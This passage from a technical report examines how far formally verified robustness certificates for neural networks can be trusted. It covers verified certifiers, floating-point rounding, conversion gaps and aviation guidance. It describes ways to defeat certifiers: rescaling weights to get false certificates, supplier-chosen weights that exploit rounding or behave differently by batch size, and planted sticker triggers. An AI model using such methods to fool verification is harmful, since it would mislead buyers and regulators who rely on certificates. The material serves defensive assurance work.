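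That paper also proves that ProveSound's method is sound, relative to a precise definition of how ConstraintFlow programs behave. But the proofs don't cover a verifier's search or its own code for the rules.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

The Lipschitz check is short enough that the certifier's own code can be verified. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this in Dafny, a language with a prover that checks whether each piece of code does what the programmer has specified. They proved that if the program certifies an output for radius ε, the network predicts the same class for every input within ε of the input that produced that output.

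While working on the program, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, whose method they had adopted:

- If several classes tied for the highest score, the certifier treated none of them as a competitor. It therefore certified any input for which all scores were equal, at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- To avoid dividing by zero, the certifier added 10^−9 to a number that it divided by. For layers with small weights, this made the Lipschitz constants far too small.
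- For weights around 10^−38, rounding reduced the Lipschitz constants to zero, so every output passed at every radius.

An attacker could easily exploit the small-weight fault. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy that had not been trained for robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, all of which the certifier had reported as robust.

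The old certifier also had a design problem because it estimated spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues note that stopping the method early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues therefore used Gram iteration.

Dafny turns real numbers into exact fractions when it compiles a program, which removes floating-point rounding from the certifier but makes it slow. Gram iteration would soon make the fractions enormous, so the certifier cuts each entry to 16 decimal places and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. Computing the Lipschitz constants still took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The certifier does this only once per network, and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each output.

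The verified program certified almost as many test images as the old one. It certified 0.02 percentage points fewer on MNIST and 0.30 fewer on CIFAR-10, which was the largest difference.

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes the network computes with real numbers, so Murray's counterexamples could refute the program's certificates without revealing any mistake in the proof.

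### What the user still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to mean what it says. Murray's method from 2026, which subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin, closes one gap in the trusted base of Tobler and colleagues but opens another:

| Part of the trusted base | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Network that the theorem describes | Real arithmetic, no biases | Floating point with standard rounding |
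| Axioms | Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, facts about spectral norms | Facts about spectral norms |
| Program that checks the proof | Dafny | Rocq |
| Program that issues certificates | Verified, then compiled | Unverified Python |
| Import of the weights | Unverified | Unverified |

A person has to read the theorem statement and check that its definitions match a real network, because Dafny and Rocq can confirm only that the theorem follows from those definitions. For example, Tobler and colleagues define a network without biases, so their theorem does not apply to a network that has them. The certificates would still be true in real arithmetic, because biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants, but the user would need to know that.

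Murray developed the Rocq proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. This division of work is sensible because Rocq rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so a human reader can concentrate on the parts that Rocq cannot check.

Axioms need the same attention, because a single false one can make anything provable. The axioms here are standard results that mathematicians proved long ago, so the remaining risk is that someone wrote one down incorrectly.

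The proof-checking programs can also have bugs. Dafny depends on Z3, one of the SMT solvers in which *Once4All* found bugs. Rocq relies on a much smaller core. Dafny must also compile the verified program, and a mistake in the compiler or in the library for fractions could produce a false certificate.

A script exports the weights from the training software to the certifier. If it rounds them to a few decimal places or leaves out a bias, the certificate applies to a different network from the one that was trained. The deployed network must also do its arithmetic the way the theorem assumes. Murray's theorem covers additions in any order, but it doesn't cover libraries that use Winograd convolution.

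Murray's Python program is the largest remaining gap. AI tools also helped write it, but no prover checks it. A mistake as simple as using the unit roundoff of the wrong number format would invalidate the bound on the rounding error without affecting the Rocq proof. The evidence that the program is correct comes from tests, such as its rejection of every certificate that Murray had refuted.

For a 32-bit network from an untrusted supplier, Murray's certificate is still better. The supplier can exploit the gap in the theorem of Tobler and colleagues by choosing weights that inflate the rounding error, whereas nobody has reported a false certificate from the Python program. A verified version of that program would close the gap, and the check is short enough to make this realistic. Verifying the computation of the spectral norms would be harder, because the proof would have to follow the program's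 floating-point operations.

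## What a certificate can support in a safety case

Even a fully verified certifier would only prove a property of the network, but regulators who approve an aircraft or a medical device have to judge the whole system. They may ask for a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A certificate can be part of the evidence. How much it contributes depends on the assumptions that connect it to the running system, and on whether anyone is trying to violate those assumptions.

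### From the network to the whole system

Cordeiro and colleagues split the safety argument into three steps: the network has a certain property, any network with that property gives acceptable answers about real objects, and any component that gives such answers keeps the surrounding program safe. A verifier's certificate supports only the first step.

A true certificate may not cover every encounter the engineers had in mind. For example, one ACAS Xu property concerns an aircraft that is directly ahead and closing, and the network receives the distance as a scaled number. Suppose the engineers want to cover distances up to 10,000 feet and write the property for inputs up to 10,000/60,000, or about 0.167, but the running program divides by 50,000. An aircraft 9,000 feet away then produces an input of 0.18, which is outside the verified region.

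Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. They know of only one language, Vehicle, that tries to close it. Vehicle's users state the property in real units, together with the scaling, and the compiler generates the query for the verifier.

A robustness certificate also does not show that the predicted class is correct. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate only proves that it makes the same mistake on every image it covers. The safety case therefore also needs evidence of accuracy and a reason to think that certificates for test images are relevant to the inputs the system will meet. One way to avoid relying on test images is to certify each input as it arrives and switch to a safe fallback when the check fails. This is realistic for a check that takes milliseconds, like Murray's.

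### The implementation gap

The first step also assumes that the verified network is the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of a trained network to the ONNX format as largely manual and unverified. There is no translation from the ONNX file back to the original program, yet most papers assume that a result for the file also holds for the program. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap.

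An ONNX file does not specify the order of operations. The software that runs it may merge layers, or shift all the inputs to a softmax by a constant to avoid overflow, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime does not.

Cordeiro and colleagues see this as a problem of programming-language design. Ideally, they argue, developers would write the training program, the network and the property in a single language that precisely defines every operation. They compare existing tools on five features: precise definitions, support for closing each of the two gaps, checkable proofs, and training towards a stated property. No tool has all five, and α,β-CROWN, which regularly wins the verification competition, has none.

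This diagnosis is convincing for accidental mistakes that a good compiler could catch, such as a misread property or the wrong scaling factor, but less convincing for rounding. A language can prescribe one order of addition for every sum, but then the library and the chip have to follow it, which may make them slower. If the language permits several orders, someone still has to bound the error for all of them. A better language would make the assumption about rounding explicit without proving that it holds.

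The same issue arises in a wider debate about machine-checked guarantees for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to symbolic models, which may not match the physical world. False certificates caused by rounding support this objection, because even a small network can behave differently from its mathematical description. But rounding is unusually easy to account for in a proof, because the floating-point standard defines the result of each basic operation exactly, and nobody has such an exact description of road traffic or the human body.

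### A developer's own network

Rounding is a minor concern when a developer trains and verifies a network that nobody attacks, provided the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic and has ordinary weights. Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images on three such networks. They were small and fully connected, and the certifier usually left some slack. But the result arose because rounding errors are tiny compared with most margins, and that should hold for many other networks too.

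How often rounding errors matter also depends on how often the system makes decisions. If a system made ten decisions per second and rounding changed one in a million, this would happen about once every 28 hours. A wrong steering command lasting a tenth of a second may do no harm, but wrongly firing an airbag could. Even so, the digit classifier in Murray's experiment misclassifies 1.6% of ordinary test images, so its ordinary mistakes would be far more common than rounding failures at that rate.

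The developer should worry more about bugs in the verifier, errors in the conversion and badly stated properties. These can invalidate certificates at inputs far from any boundary, as the average-pooling bug did. A second verifier with separate code, or a proof checked by an independent program, would therefore help this developer more than a tighter bound on the rounding error.

This changes if the safety case uses the certificate to claim that something can never happen. A single exception, however unlikely, makes that claim false. The developer then has to account for rounding error in the proof or weaken the claim.

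### Inputs from outsiders

An attacker can search for an input on which the verifier's guarantee fails. Jia and Rinard write that a verifier that does not model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively "fails to provide any safety guarantee" against malicious inputs or networks. Strictly speaking, they are right, because a guarantee for every input cannot have exceptions. But their statement is too strong as an estimate of the risk to an honestly trained network.

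The attack produces a certified image and a nearby one that the network puts in a different class. The attacker gains something only if the system relies on the first image's certificate when it handles the second. If the system certifies each input as it arrives, the second image should fail the check because it lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. If the developer certified a fixed set of test images before release, the attacker cannot replace them with borderline ones. The attack would work best against a service that lets the same person choose both images, such as one that certifies a photograph at registration and later trusts the network's answer for slightly different copies.

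Camera noise would drown out the tiny changes used in this attack. But Möller, Pirch and colleagues got conflicting results from two libraries with only ordinary image files, so a certificate should at least name the library that the system uses.

Verifier bugs are also more dangerous when attackers choose the inputs. A counterexample that the verifier missed because of a bug may have a large margin for the wrong class, so the attacker can use it without controlling the last digits. A developer who expects attacks should therefore check the verifier's proofs and account for rounding. Accounting for rounding removed few certificates on most of the networks Murray tested.

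### Untrusted weights

Jia and Rinard's warning applies fully when someone else supplies the weights. A buyer cannot rely on the lack of failures on honestly trained networks, because the supplier can choose weights that make the rounding errors large, as Murray did with large cancelling biases.

A supplier who also knows the deployment environment can make the network pass the buyer's tests. One of the altered digit classifiers built by Szász and colleagues worked normally on a GPU when Flux, a machine-learning library, processed ten images at a time. It misclassified nearly all of the images when Flux processed them one at a time on the same GPU. MIPVerify and several other verifiers did not detect the problem. A buyer who tested this network in batches and then used it on single images would have had no warning from the test or the certificate.

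Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers "will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment", because covering every possible environment would be too demanding. Murray's later method needs weaker assumptions because it allows any order of addition. Integer arithmetic is another option.

Even when a robustness certificate is true, the supplier has an easier way to cheat than exploiting rounding. A certificate for a radius of 0.1 per pixel does not cover a sticker that turns twenty pixels from black to white, so the supplier can train the network to react to such a sticker. To rule this out, the buyer needs either a certificate for a property that covers the sticker or control over the training.

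### What aviation guidance asks

Aviation regulators have started to address the step from a trained model to a running one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers it in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Under this guidance, developers should set tolerances for how far the running model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, identify every conversion and optimisation, and verify that none has "adversely altered the defined model properties". EASA expects this verification to require special methods, such as formal ones.

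Under EASA's guidance, applicants should assess differences between the training platform and the platform on which they verify the running model, including those in mathematical libraries. EASA drops this requirement if applicants verify all the model's properties on the target platform.

These objectives suit a certificate well, but a tolerance is useful only if it is small compared with the margin. If each score may change by up to 0.001, a margin may change by up to 0.002. A certificate that proves a margin of at least 0.01 throughout the ball would then also hold for the running model, while one that proves only a positive margin might not. The tolerance must also hold for every input in the ball. Comparing the two models on test data, which is one of the methods EASA suggests, cannot show this.

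EASA lists Winograd convolution among the optimisations that developers may use at this stage, provided they confirm that it does not change the model's behaviour beyond the tolerances. This condition matters because Winograd gave Jia and Rinard their highest success rate. For GPUs, EASA says that existing hardware guidance is not enough and that new guidance will have to be developed. It calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says current ones appear limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using MILP tools to find adversarial test cases, which does not require the tools to be sound.

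Issue 02 dates from March 2024 and is not presented as "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA (2026) has since published a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more automated systems. The formal rules are also unfinished. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation in 2026. The agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

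SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation based on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and do not change after training. Developers may not use it for functions above assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most critical. It also excludes information security, so it does not cover malicious inputs or weights.

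The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and treats supporting hardware such as GPUs as "random hardware". This wording suggests a concern with chips that break down, which is a separate problem from a GPU that works as designed but adds numbers in a different order.

The presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security has the same target date.

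EASA's treatment of software tools could also favour verifiers that produce proofs. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) states that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA applies this principle only to AI-based tools, but it would make equal sense for neural network verifiers. A developer could then use a fast, unapproved verifier, as long as a trusted program checks every proof.

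### A well-scoped certificate

A certificate should state its assumptions precisely enough for someone else to check them. The following invented example is for a fully connected digit classifier and uses a method like Murray's:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model file | SHA-256 hash of the file that the running program loads, with all weights and biases in 32-bit format |
| Property | Every 32-bit input within Euclidean distance 0.3 of image 17 gets class 7, with every margin above zero; hash of the image file |
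| Input processing | The program divides each pixel by 255 in 32-bit arithmetic; the certificate applies to the result |
| Number format | 32-bit IEEE 754, round to nearest, gradual underflow, no lower-precision modes |
| Runtime | Version 2.3 of the inference program; compiler version and options, with fused multiply-add switched off |
| Hardware | Any processor that follows IEEE 754 for these operations |
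| Summation orders | Any order or grouping of the products in a sum; no Winograd or Fourier methods |
| Verifier | Version 1.4, hash of its source code, settings |
| Checker | Rocq 8.20.1 for the proof of the method, with a list of axioms; a second program, with its own version and hash, for the calculations |

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The running program should compute the model file's hash when it starts and refuse to run if the hash differs from the one in the certificate. This catches a retrained network or a rounded weight, but it does not show that the file matches the network the developer originally trained, which the developer has to check separately.

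Because the certificate holds for any summation order, it remains valid if the user moves the program to a processor with more cores or changes the batch size. It no longer applies if the user switches to 16-bit arithmetic or lets the compiler fuse multiplications and additions. Fusing would probably reduce the rounding error, but Murray's proof does not cover it. Many fast libraries fuse these operations by default, so disabling fusing could make the program considerably slower.

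A certificate for one exact summation order could allow a smaller margin, but any update that changed the order would invalidate it.

An untrusted supplier could falsify every line of the table. The buyer should therefore compute the hashes and run the checker themselves, using a copy that did not come from the supplier. The buyer should also choose the property to verify, since the supplier could pick an image and a radius that avoid a planted trigger.

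The entry for the verifier remains useful after the certificate has passed every check. If the verifier's developers later find a bug in version 1.4, users can look up which of their certificates depend on that version and verify those networks again.
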